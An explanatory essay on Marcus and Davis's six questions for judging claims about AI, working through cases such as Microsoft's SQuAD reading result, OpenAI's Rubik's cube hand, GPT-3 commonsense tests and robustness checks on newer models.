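# Marcus and Davis's six questions for judging claims about AI

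## What the six questions are and why they were written

In their book *Rebooting AI*, published in September 2019, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis list six questions for readers to ask about any reported success in artificial intelligence. The questions concern what the system did, how general the result is, whether outsiders can try it, which humans it beat, how far the task goes toward real machine intelligence, and how well the system copes when conditions change. They argue more broadly in the book that the AI of the time was much narrower than most people believed.

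Marcus is a cognitive scientist with a doctorate from MIT. He became a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. When the book came out, he was running another company, Robust.AI. Davis is a professor of computer science at New York University. He works on commonsense reasoning, the everyday inferences people make without noticing, such as that a dropped glass will probably break. Programmers have found these inferences hard to build into machines.

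According to their publisher, Penguin Random House, Marcus and Davis argued that AI's successes had come in closed systems with fixed rules, and that the methods that work there are too narrow for an open-ended world. They wanted researchers to give machines common sense and "deep understanding" instead of relying on statistics and ever larger collections of data. They mainly criticized deep learning, in which a program finds patterns in very large data sets. Marcus prefers hybrids that combine deep learning with the older approach of encoding knowledge in explicit symbols. Both men had therefore taken a side in a dispute about how to build AI when they wrote the list. Someone who disagrees with them could still ask most of the questions, though question 5 is harder to separate from their views.

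### The list

The wording below comes from *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, an essay in the business publication Quartz that Marcus and Davis adapted from the book. Quartz credits Marcus alone, but he writes as one of "two scientists who have spent our careers studying AI". Several of the examples are about reading because the essay opens with press coverage of a Microsoft program that supposedly read as well as a person.

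1. "Stripping away the rhetoric, what did the AI system actually do here?" A "reading system" may really read, or it may only highlight relevant bits of text.
2. How general is the result? A reading test may measure all aspects of reading or "just a tiny slice of it", and a program that learned from fiction may fail on the news.
3. Is there a demo? A demo here is a version of the system that outsiders can try on inputs of their own choosing, so a company's video does not count. Without one, the essay warns, "you should be worried about how robust the results are".
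4. If someone claims that the system is better than humans, then which humans, and how much better? The comparison might be with college professors, who read for a living, or with bored workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who earn a penny a sentence.
5. How far does success at this task go toward "genuine AI"? The phrase means a machine with flexible, general understanding, close to what others call artificial general intelligence. Marcus and Davis ask whether the task is an academic exercise or something of use in the real world.
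6. How robust is the system? Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions differ from those in training or testing. The example is a driverless car that learned to drive by day and then meets night, snow, or a detour sign missing from its map.

Question 4 usually comes up because of a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A press office can easily turn a higher score on one benchmark into a claim about a whole human ability.

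The gloss on question 5 doesn't fit the question well, because a program can be very useful in the real world without bringing general intelligence any closer, and an academic exercise can be a real step toward it.

### A second version, for researchers

Marcus restated the list a couple of months later in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, an essay for The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. The questions hardly change, but most of the examples do. Under question 2, he now asks whether a driving system that works in Phoenix would work in Mumbai, and whether a system that handles a Rubik's cube could open bottles. Under question 6, his example is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. He writes that it plays well on the standard 19-by-19 board but would need retraining for a rectangular one, and that "the lack of transfer is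 telling". He drops the professors from question 4 but keeps the point that low-wage workers with little incentive to do well may not show the limits of human ability.

The driverless car, which illustrated robustness in Quartz, illustrates generality in The Gradient. Retraining, which Quartz mentions only under question 6, also appears under question 2 in The Gradient. The two questions overlap, so it matters little which one a given doubt falls under. Roughly, question 2 is about how much of a skill the result covers, while question 6 is about whether the performance survives a change of circumstances. Moving a driverless car from Phoenix to Mumbai tests both. Marcus was still using the example in 2022, when he said in an Undark interview, *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI*, that current systems would not even understand what a rickshaw is.

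The larger change is that in The Gradient Marcus wants journalists and researchers to ask the same questions about their own work, whereas the Quartz essay is for people reading the news. He wants researchers to answer them in a section on limits in the discussion part of each paper. He opens with a tweet by the researcher Sebastian Risi, who had suggested a mandatory field for limitations in every abstract. He criticizes DeepMind, whose papers in *Nature* on AlphaGo and on the video game StarCraft had, he writes, "essentially no discussion of potential limits". He praises talks by Pieter Abbeel and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent deep learning researchers, for being open about how far the field had to go.

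This version requires more of researchers, and it seems the more practical of the two. A newspaper reader usually has no way to find out how much retraining a system would need, while the people who built it either know or could run the experiment.

### Three reasons people overestimate AI

Marcus and Davis call the distance between ambition and reality in AI the "AI chasm", and the first chapter of the book, "Mind the Gap", divides its causes into three gaps. One is the "gullibility gap", which Marcus described to Undark as the gap "between our understanding of what these machines do and what they actually ...". People see something human-like and assume there is a mind behind it. His standard example is ELIZA, a program from 1965 that matched keywords and replied in the manner of a therapist. Some users discussed their private lives with it even though it understood nothing. Another of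 his examples is the Google engineer who thought the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient.

A second gap concerns easy and hard problems. Elizabeth Whitworth, in a guide to the book for the summary service Shortform, describes it as the mistaken belief that progress on small computing challenges is progress toward larger goals. Chess and a laboratory staircase both have clear rules and boundaries. A robot that has learned to avoid every obstacle on the laboratory stairs still hasn't encountered most of the things it could trip over in a house.

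The best available description of the remaining gap is in PrometheusRoot's *Rebooting AI*, an unsigned online summary, which says that people mistake a demonstration that works in a curated setting for a product that works in real-world conditions. This account is secondhand, but it matches what Marcus has written elsewhere. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) contrasts robust intelligence with "pointillistic" intelligence, which succeeds in many cases but fails in other, similar-looking ones, with little warning of which will fail. A few successes by a pointillistic system are therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in the next case.

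Most of the six questions can be read as remedies for these gaps. Readers can guard against gullibility by asking what the system did and trying it themselves. Questions 2 and 5 address the mistake of confusing easy problems with hard ones, and questions 3 and 6 address the mistake of confusing a good demonstration with a dependable product. Question 4 doesn't clearly match any of the gaps. It addresses a weakness in how researchers make comparisons, which can mislead even a reader who isn't gullible.

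### The argument about hype

The gaps explain why readers are easy to mislead, and Marcus and Davis also describe who misleads them. First, companies issue press releases that present what the Quartz essay calls "minor progress" as a revolution. Facebook, for instance, built an experimental program that could read a summary of *The Lord of the Rings* only five lines long and say where the characters and objects were at the end. Slate's headline was "Facebook Thinks It Has Found the Secret to Making Bots Less Dumb". The press has its own reason to repeat these claims, since the public loves stories of revolution and is bored by small advances. In The Gradient, Marcus also blames researchers, whose funding and even salaries can depend on publicity, and who often stay silent when reporters get their work wrong.

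He gives three cases from the autumn of 2019. In one, OpenAI had taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and many people thought the system had learned to solve the puzzle. It had learned only the finger movements, while an algorithm from 1992 worked out which faces to turn. The cube contained Bluetooth sensors, and even in the best case the hand solved only 20% of fully scrambled cubes. Readers who asked question 1 would have caught the error. The *Washington Post* later ran a correction.

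The second case came from physics. According to a report, a neural network solved the three-body problem (how three objects move under one another's gravity) 100 million times faster than conventional methods. The network approximated a simplified version, with two degrees of freedom instead of the usual ten and three objects of equal mass. This simplification falls under question 2.

The third case was an interview with GPT-2, an OpenAI program that generates text. *The Economist* published the interview and described the answers as "unedited", but a journalist had actually chosen each one from five candidates for coherence and humor. This is cherry-picking, which means showing only the outputs that support a claim. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson tweeted that the answers were more coherent than those of many humans, then issued a correction. Marcus found that the original tweet got about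 75 retweets for every retweet of the correction.

The ratio comes from a single pair of tweets, so it cannot show how widely corrections spread in general or how many people stayed misled. Marcus did not count readers for the physics story. He wrote only that he "would not be surprised" by a similar ratio between readers of the original report and readers of his and Davis's critique. Corrections plausibly reach fewer people than errors do, but the claim needs better evidence than this.

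Marcus's picture of the press and the research community is also open to dispute. Whitworth points out that journalists do not always repeat what companies tell them: in 2023 some outlets criticized Tesla for showing off its self-driving system in ideal road conditions. The machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho objected, in *a short note on “Rebooting AI” by Marcus & Davis*, that machine learning researchers had already reported nearly all the failures in the book, or Marcus and Davis had found them by playing with products and demos. On his account, researchers lead the search for weaknesses, and journalists seldom write about that work. He also disliked scientific arguments that rest on "a few manually selected examples". That complaint applies equally to Marcus's evidence about hype, since three misreported results in a few weeks show that the problem exists but not how common it is.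 Cho still thought the book useful for laypeople and said he would recommend it to his parents.

Marcus also worried that hype could drive away funding. He compares overpromising to overfishing, where each boat gains by taking more until the stock crashes and everyone suffers. For AI, the crash would be an "AI winter", a period when funders lose faith and withdraw. He dates the first to 1974, after an earlier cycle of hype and disappointment. By 2019 he saw possible signs of another. Facebook had canceled M, a personal assistant it had launched in 2015. The MD Anderson cancer center had pulled out of its work with IBM's Watson after disappointing results. Driverless cars, which many people had expected by 2020, were still years off except in limited conditions. He thought a delay of a year or two would do no harm, but the risk would grow with every missed deadline.

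Seven years later, that winter has not come. Investment has grown enormously, and some of the overdue technology has arrived, including driverless taxis in several cities. The argument has so far been a poor forecast of funding. The case for the questions does not depend on that forecast, because readers who want to know whether a headline is true have reason to ask them during a boom too.

### An earlier list, and what became of this one

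Stephen Merity, who writes as Smerity, suggested questions for judging AI claims before Marcus and Davis did, in a 2016 blog post called *It's ML, not magic*. He compared the fashion for calling products "AI" to the dot-com bubble, when a company could raise its valuation by adding ".com" to its name. He told journalists and investors to ask which cases a system will fail on, how much training data it needs, and how its accuracy changes as the input gets longer. He also warned that test data rarely resemble what a system meets in real use. A standard data set in language research consisted mainly of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989, and programs that did very well on it could do far worse on scientific articles or tweets.

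Much of this reappears in questions 2 and 6. But Merity also asks how well a very simple method would do, which Marcus and Davis do not. He notes that on some benchmarks of questions about pictures, a program that never sees the pictures can beat more complex ones that do. He also gives demos less weight than they do, and writes that seeing a system work in front of you is "anecdata" unless someone has also evaluated it properly. That is a fair limit on question 3, since a curious reader can expose a weakness in a few tries but cannot measure how often it occurs.

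There is little evidence of the list's later use. Big Think, a producer of educational videos, released a seven-minute film in which Marcus presents the questions, and a few sites reposted it, including the magazine Orbiter in *Artificial Hype?*. The blurb circulated with the film mentions only two of the six questions, those about the demo and the narrowness of the task. These reposts don't show that teachers or newsrooms adopted the list.

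Nobody appears to have tested whether the list makes people better judges of AI news, and Marcus reports no trial of it in either essay. A trial would be fairly easy to run. Two groups would read the same news stories about AI, but only one would also get the questions, and researchers would compare what each group believed with what the underlying papers support. The stories would have to include some accurate reports of large advances, because if they were all exaggerated, a list that only made people more doubtful would score well.

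## Checking what was done, how general it is and which humans were beaten

Readers can usually answer questions 1, 2 and 4 from the research paper behind the headline, without trying the system themselves. They don't need to follow the whole paper, only to check five things in it.

1. **The task.** What exactly did the system have to produce?
2. **The inputs.** What did it receive, including any help the headline leaves out, such as extra sensors or simplified conditions?
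3. **The scoring rule.** What counted as a right answer, and would another reasonable rule change the winner?
4. **The parts that did not learn.** Many systems combine a trained network with ordinary hand-written software, and the software may do the part that sounds most impressive.
5. **The people compared.** Who were they, what did they earn, and how did the researchers turn their answers into one score?

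To answer question 1, what the system did, a reader identifies the task, the inputs and the parts of the system that were not learned. To answer question 2, how general the result is, the reader compares the task with the skill named in the headline. The answer to question 4, which humans were beaten, depends on the scoring rule and on who the people were.

### The Microsoft reading claim

On January 15, 2018, Microsoft announced an AI that could read a document and "answer questions about it as well as a person". Newsweek followed with the headline "Robots Can Now Read Better than Humans, Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk". This is the main example in the Quartz essay, where Marcus points out that there were no robots and no jobs were at risk.

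The claim rested on a benchmark called the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016, *SQuAD*) built it from 536 Wikipedia articles. They paid crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for money, to write questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 questions, each answered by a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water that falls "under gravity", and the correct answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity".

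So, in the terms of question 1, the system highlighted text and never had to compose an answer. *R-NET*, Microsoft's paper on the model, explains that the model's last component locates the answer in the passage. The answer was always there, because this version of the test had no deliberately unanswerable questions.

Marcus slightly overstates the case when he calls SQuAD one of the easiest reading tests imaginable. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions by hand and found that 13.6% required combining several sentences. In 64.1%, the question and the answer sentence differed in grammatical structure, so simple word matching would not always work. Still, a fairly basic statistical model picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, and most of the remaining difficulty lay in finding exactly where the answer began and ended. That supports Marcus's main point that the test was about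 highlighting answers in the text.

### Two scores, two winners

SQuAD has two scoring rules. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". The other rule, F1, gives partial credit. It combines precision (P), the share of the words in the system's answer that also appear in the reference answer, with recall (R), the share of the reference answer's words that the system found:

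F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough", the exact match score is 0. F1 ignores "the", which leaves four words in the reference. Both of the system's words are among them, so P is 1, R is 1/2 and the F1 score is 2/3. When a question has several reference answers, the highest score is used.

Microsoft's announcement relied on the exact-match score. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, who submitted a rival system two days after Microsoft, reported both scores in *Multi-granularity hierarchical attention fusion networks for reading comprehension and question answering* (2018).

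| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, single model | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| Microsoft, ensemble | 82.650 | 88.5 |
| Alibaba, ensemble | 82.440 | 88.6 |
| Humans | 82.304 | 91.2 |

Microsoft's ensemble, a group of trained models that answer jointly, beat the human score by about a third of a point on exact match but lost by 2.7 points on F1. The test set is about a tenth of the data, or roughly 10,000 questions, so the exact-match margin was roughly 35 questions. Microsoft's single model lost on both measures. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), no system passed the human F1 score until September 2018, eight months after the headlines.

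F1 is probably the fairer measure here. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people missed an exact match mostly because they included or left out inessential words, as in the monsoon example, and few readers would call that a failure to understand. A system trained on tens of thousands of answers from crowdworkers can learn where they tend to cut a phrase, while someone new to the task has to guess.

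### Who the humans were

The human score of 82.304 pools answers from different people. For each test question, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers from other crowdworkers. They treated the second answer as the human's and used the others as references, so the score measures how often a worker agreed with the rest.

They suggested a pace of five questions every two minutes and paid $9 an hour, which comes to 24 seconds and six cents per answer. Full Fact (2018), a British fact-checking organization, also gave the six-cent figure and compared it with the $1 million prize when IBM's Watson played two former champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Six cents is more than the penny a sentence in Marcus and Davis's question 4, but these people still had little reason to do their best.

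Nobody showed that boredom lowered the score, but the method of measurement clearly mattered. The original SQuAD paper reported human scores on the test set of only 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1, and Microsoft would have beaten both. The higher figures in the table come from a slightly later version of the data. *NewsQA* (2016), the paper on a rival benchmark, measured human F1 on SQuAD with another method and got 80.7, while Stanford's figure at the time was 90.5.

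The human score may also have been too low. When Rajpurkar's group released a second version of SQuAD, they acknowledged in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) that testing one person per question had probably underestimated human accuracy. For that version, they collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote. A lead of a third of a point means very little when reasonable changes of method can move the human score by several points in either direction.

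SQuAD was not unusual in this. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of natural language understanding (NLU). The best systems outscored people on six of the ten. But on nearly all of the tests, people answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered, in the worst case 100 questions, or 3% of the set. Their pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for one test no figure was published.

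Some of the official answers were also doubtful. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true", so anyone who answers based on the passage is marked wrong.

Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the systems' lead. People beat the systems on three of the six tests that paid $23.75 an hour and on one of the other four, but this is only weak support because the tests differed in many other ways. The mismatched samples and wrong answers are stronger reasons to doubt the comparison, because they make it unreliable whatever the workers earned. Newer systems have long since overtaken the ones in this study, but human baselines often stay in use for years, so it is worth checking when and how a baseline was measured, even for a recent claim.

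### What the test left out

Question 2 is about how broadly SQuAD tests reading. Marcus and Davis answer it with a story about two children, Chloe and Alexander, who go for a walk and see a dog and a tree. Alexander also sees a cat and points it out to Chloe, and she goes to pet it. A program like Microsoft's could answer "Who went for a walk?" because the words "Chloe and Alexander" are in the text, but it could not answer "Did Chloe see the cat?" or "Was Chloe frightened by the cat?" Those answers are not in the text, though any reader knows that she saw the cat and was not frightened, since she went to pet it.

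Marcus and Davis do not report trying these questions on the system, but they did not need to for this purpose, because a program that can only return a piece of the passage cannot answer "yes" if the word isn't there. This restricts the form of the answers but does not rule out all inference. "Who saw the cat?" has a correct span, "Chloe and Alexander", and finding it requires working out that Chloe saw the cat too. SQuAD could have included many questions like that, but the hand count by Rajpurkar and colleagues suggests that it had relatively few. Current chatbots write their answers freely, so this limit does not apply to them.

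Microsoft's own post was more careful than its headline. Linn, who wrote it, quoted Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia as saying that people were still much better than machines at understanding the complexity and nuance of language. She also gave an example much like the one about the cat. A computer might read in one sentence that John Smith was born in Hawaii and in another that Hawaii is in the US, and have to work out whether he is a US citizen.

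Elsewhere in the post, though, she suggested that the technology could help doctors and lawyers search long documents for medical findings or legal precedents. Durusau (2018) objected in *For Some Definition of “Read” and “Answer”* that picking a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph is very different from finding an answer in a long legal document. Microsoft itself later wrote that such systems perform worse on specialized documents.

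Researchers call the underlying issue construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that mistaken accounts of what benchmarks measure are a major source of hype. If a model gets a high score on a multiple-choice test, researchers should report just that, and not that the model understands language. In one of the essay's examples, Niven and Kao found that BERT, an early language model from Google, had done well on a test of reasoning about arguments by using statistical cues in the data. Thais does not count how many benchmarks have this kind of flaw, so the essay gives readers reason to check a benchmark but not to assume that it is bad.

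A practical way to check is to read ten of the test questions. Most papers print a few, and the gap between the task and the headline is often obvious from them.

### The robot hand

Marcus's accounts in The Gradient of the Rubik's cube hand and the three-body network match the original papers fairly well. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) say plainly that they took the moves from an existing program, the Kociemba solver, and describe their problem as one of sensing and control.

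Two networks did learn, both in simulation. One controlled the fingers, and the other estimated the cube's position from three cameras. A motion capture system tracked the fingertips. In the best runs, sensors inside the cube also measured how far each face had turned.

The 20% success rate is correct, but it comes from two successes in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. All ten trials used the same scramble. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which the team considered equally hard because both directions involve the same kinds of moves. When the hand relied on cameras alone for the angles of the faces, it completed none of its ten trials.

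The best version of OpenAI's system might have succeeded more than 20% of the time on ordinary scrambled cubes. The test sequence needed 26 quarter turns, the most that any cube can require, and only about three arrangements of the cube require that many. The system got through at least half of the sequence in six of the ten trials.

For question 2, Marcus asked whether the system could open bottles. Nothing in the paper suggests it could. Akkaya and colleagues trained each control network on a single task, either turning the cube or rotating a plain block.

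### The three-body problem

The physics result was much narrower than its headline. In *Newton vs the machine*, Breen, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict where three objects would be after a given time. The objects had equal mass, started at rest and lay in one plane, so two numbers were enough to describe any starting position. The best network covered only 3.9 time units, where one unit is roughly the time an object takes to cross the system.

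The speed figure needs a similar check. Breen and colleagues write in their abstract that the network was "up to" 100 million times faster than an existing solver called Brutus. On average it was about 100,000 times faster, a thousandth of the figure in the headline. The comparison also leaves out preparation time. The network learned from 9,900 Brutus simulations, and generating the data took more than ten days of computer time. A scientist who needed only a few answers would do better to run Brutus directly, but the network saves time for someone who needs a great many, as in the star cluster simulations that Breen and colleagues had in mind.

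Marcus also complained that the network approximated the answer and did not solve the problem in the classical sense. This is his weaker objection, because Brutus also produces numerical approximations, although it can make them as precise as the user likes. The network's accuracy matters more, and Breen and colleagues describe errors of up to about a tenth of the starting distance between the farthest object and the center. Part of the network's extra speed came from accepting less precision.

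### When the setup changes the score

The robot hand's learned and unlearned parts were easy to tell apart once someone looked. Today's claims are usually about a language model working inside a test setup, which is the software, tools and instructions around it. The setup may let the model keep notes, run code or try again after a mistake. This can change the score a great deal, but the model's name doesn't include the setup.

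Suppose company A's model scores 95% on a reasoning test in a setup that the company adapted for it, but 70% in the standard setup, where company B's model scores 80%. A reader who saw the 95% but not the 70% would think company A's model was stronger on this test, but company B's does better when both use the standard setup.

Company A's standard score would allow a fair comparison between models, while its adapted score would show what the model can do with software that suits it, which may be closer to how customers will use it. Comparing one company's adapted score with another's standard score would be a mistake. So for question 1, "the AI system" has to include the setup.

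Question 4 applies to newer tests too. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a reasoning test made up of interactive environments and reported that humans could solve all of them, while leading models scored under 1%. This could mean that a typical person solves every environment, or only that at least one person solved each. A model with a perfect score would match a typical person in the first case, but outperform most people in the second.

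## Trying the system and testing its robustness

Papers help less with question 3, on demos, and question 6, on robustness. To answer either, a reader has to use the system or find someone who has tested it.

### What a demo adds to a paper

A paper usually gives average scores on a fixed test and a few outputs that the researchers picked. An average score can hide how much the results depend on the wording of the input. With a demo, outsiders can try inputs that the builders never planned for, and change one detail at a time to see what happens. Marcus and Davis did this for *Rebooting AI* with Talk to Books, a Google service that answered questions with passages from books. According to their updates page for the book, they asked it in August 2019 who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, and three of the 20 passages referred to Judas, down from six in April 2018. When they changed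 "pieces of silver" to "coins", only one did. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did.

Without a demo, readers have to trust the examples a company selects. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led a Google AI group in Seattle, published some impressive conversations with LaMDA, a chatbot that the public could not use. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) reports that its author twice asked Google publicly for unedited LaMDA output and got no reply.

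### How to test fairly

Someone looking for either a failure or a success will nearly always find one if they keep trying prompts. Four habits guard against this.

1. Write the prompts, and decide what will count as a right answer, before seeing any output.
2. Try several wordings of each prompt.
3. Run each wording several times, and note the date, the model version and the settings.
4. Publish every result, and say which prompts you dropped.

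The third habit matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the word with the highest probability, and higher values give more variety.

In January 2022, Gary Smith, a critic of AI hype, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was that it depended on whether he had a TV. In March he asked twice more and got the same sensible answer both times. He concluded that OpenAI's contractors were writing better answers by hand. OpenAI denied it, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. A reader then asked GPT-3 another of Smith's questions, whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, several times in a row and got both good and bad answers. OpenAI may also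 have updated the model between January and March, but Smith's runs were too few to show whether the better answers came from an update or from chance.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* warned that a model at temperature zero may give the same wrong answer every time, even if other settings would nearly always produce the right one.

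### The GPT-3 tests

Trying a system can be hard for outsiders, as Marcus and Davis found with GPT-3. They asked for access after OpenAI announced the model in May 2020. Marcus writes in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, promised them an invitation with "special priority" but never followed up. Journalists were already using the model. That August, Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran the prompts for them, and they published the results in MIT Technology Review as *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone in November 2021.

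Most of the prompts were openings of little stories for GPT-3 to continue. In one, you have a bad cold and are very thirsty. You absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis graded each continuation as a success, a failure or flawed, where "flawed" meant nearly right or barely plausible. In June 2022 they ran the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3.

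| | Tests | Successes | Failures | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, call this a slight improvement, but the numbers can't establish even that. The success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance, is

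√(0.452 × 0.548 / 157 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 points. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about −9 to +18 points. GPT-3 could have become somewhat worse at these prompts or a great deal better.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes the tests are independent. In 2020 there were only about 80 distinct prompts, and Summers-Stay ran nearly all of them at two settings. If each prompt counts once, the interval widens to about −11 to +20. Because the same prompts appear in both years, a better analysis would count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

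Marcus and Davis didn't penalize GPT-3 for repeating the prompt in 2020, but they marked some answers as flawed for it in 2022, and this stricter grading could have hidden some improvement. The tally also counts subtle and absurd errors equally. One 2022 answer, about a restaurant that forgot to bring a soup spoon, failed only because GPT-3 suggested asking for a fork or a straw if there were no spoons. Davis and Marcus themselves noticed that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers.

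Marcus and Davis (2020) explain in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* that they designed the prompts to be difficult. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well without keeping a record. The 45% success rate on the remaining prompts is therefore weak evidence about GPT-3 in general. Marcus and Davis called the totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged anyone from using the collection to measure progress, but they used it that way themselves two years later.

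### Six failures, tried again

Davis and Marcus reran their full set of tests in response to Scott Alexander, a blogger who argues that newer models keep fixing the failures Marcus reports. Alexander had tried the six failures printed in MIT Technology Review on the newer GPT-3. In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) counted four right answers, gave half credit for one and marked one wrong. Davis and Marcus objected that retesting only failures could reveal improvement but not decline. Their full rerun did find some decline. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, there are seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

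The objection is stronger because a model can seem to improve by chance. Suppose a model never changes and has a 50% chance of answering any prompt correctly. If someone reruns six prompts it got wrong, it will answer three correctly on average, and four or more about a third of the time.

At least two of Alexander's four right answers were similar cases, because GPT-3 had already succeeded on the same prompts in 2020 at a different setting. One prompt was about getting a dining table through a narrow doorway. At temperature zero, GPT-3's answer was to saw the door in half, but at Summers-Stay's preferred settings its answer was to take the table apart. The other prompt was about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 produced text about the history of a cremation association at one setting and an acceptable answer at the other. The magazine printed the failure both times. When Davis and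 Marcus ran the six prompts on the newer version, they got three successes, one flawed answer and two failures.

The grape juice prompt is better evidence of improvement. GPT-3 had failed it in all four runs in 2020, two of them with a word missing from the prompt, so the right answer Alexander got is less likely to be luck. In Davis and Marcus's own 2022 run, GPT-3 at least didn't call the drink deadly, saying it wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine.

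### Picking the failures

An article that shows mostly failures makes a system look worse than it is, just as a company's highlights make it look better. The MIT Technology Review article included six failures and one success, which came from a reworded version of the grape juice prompt. The full tests, which the article linked to, had about as many successes as failures.

Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, says that his results are "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He left out about ten right answers on the story of Chloe, Alexander and the cat, which he and Marcus had used in 2019 to show what Microsoft's reading system could not do. The results he posted include many versions of a question about when Sally's dead cow will be alive again. One of GPT-3's answers was that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so Sally's cow would be back in nine months. The failures are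 real, but someone who saw only these would not know that GPT-3 could now handle the older example, and Davis's note lets readers allow for that.

In 2019, Cho complained that the book argued from a few hand-picked examples, and his complaint applies here too. He also wrote that whether a few trials are enough depends on the argument they are used to support, and he found some of the book's examples refreshing because they clearly exposed weaknesses. One failure refutes the claim that a system never makes a certain mistake, but it can't show how often the mistake occurs or that the system understands nothing. In 2020, Marcus and Davis went as far as writing that GPT-3 never infers anything about the world. Their own tally included 71 reasonable continuations of deliberately hard prompts, which doesn't support such a sweeping conclusion.

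A system's failures also need to be compared with human performance. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander reports asking a five-year-old the questions Marcus had asked GPT-3. She scored 73%, while GPT-3 scored 63%.

Marcus and Davis did not reply to Cho on this point, but they explained why their samples were small. They wrote in 2020 that OpenAI's refusal to give them access had forced them to test relatively few examples. Marcus added in 2022 that the best they could get by relying on favors from people with access was "a pretty good hunch". Limited access is a fair defense of the 2020 sample size, but a weaker one for June 2022, when anyone could sign up and run hundreds of prompts. It also does not explain why they discarded the prompts that AI Dungeon handled well, or why the magazine article showed so few of the successes.

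### Changing the question

A reader can test question 6 in much the same way, by changing something that should make no difference. In August 2019, Marcus and Davis gave Google Translate an English sentence about an electrician who came to fix the telephone and "works on Sunday". French uses different verbs for a person who works and a machine that works, and the program used the right one. But when they changed "electrician" to "engineer", or put the sentence in parentheses, the translation was wrong. DeepL, a rival program, translated all of these correctly but failed on a similar sentence about a plumber and a dishwasher.

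Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) have since done this on a larger scale in *MATH-Perturb*. They altered 279 of the hardest problems in a well-known set of competition mathematics questions so that the original method of solution no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.5 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. Some of the drop may have come from the altered problems being harder, rather than from the models relying on remembered methods, so it helps that the researchers also made a more lightly altered set in which the original method still worked. Much stronger models have replaced both of these, so the scores are out of date, but the same approach works on any new model.

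Altered questions also help once test prompts have been published online, because the next model may learn from them. In 2023, the forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had answered all 15 of the prompts Alexander had quoted. Several commenters suspected that the prompts had been in its training data. One commenter reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This is the right kind of check, though the sample was tiny. Testers should still publish their prompts, but they need to write new ones for the next model.

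### Driverless cars

Marcus and Davis illustrated question 6 with a driverless car that encounters darkness, snow or an unmapped detour. Seven years later, parts of that example can be checked on real streets.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, now has a good answer on night driving, since its cars routinely carry passengers after dark. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that the company was gradually opening rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities. By mid-October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a driverless car. Waymo now operates well beyond the limited conditions that Marcus allowed for in 2019, such as ideal weather and very few pedestrians.

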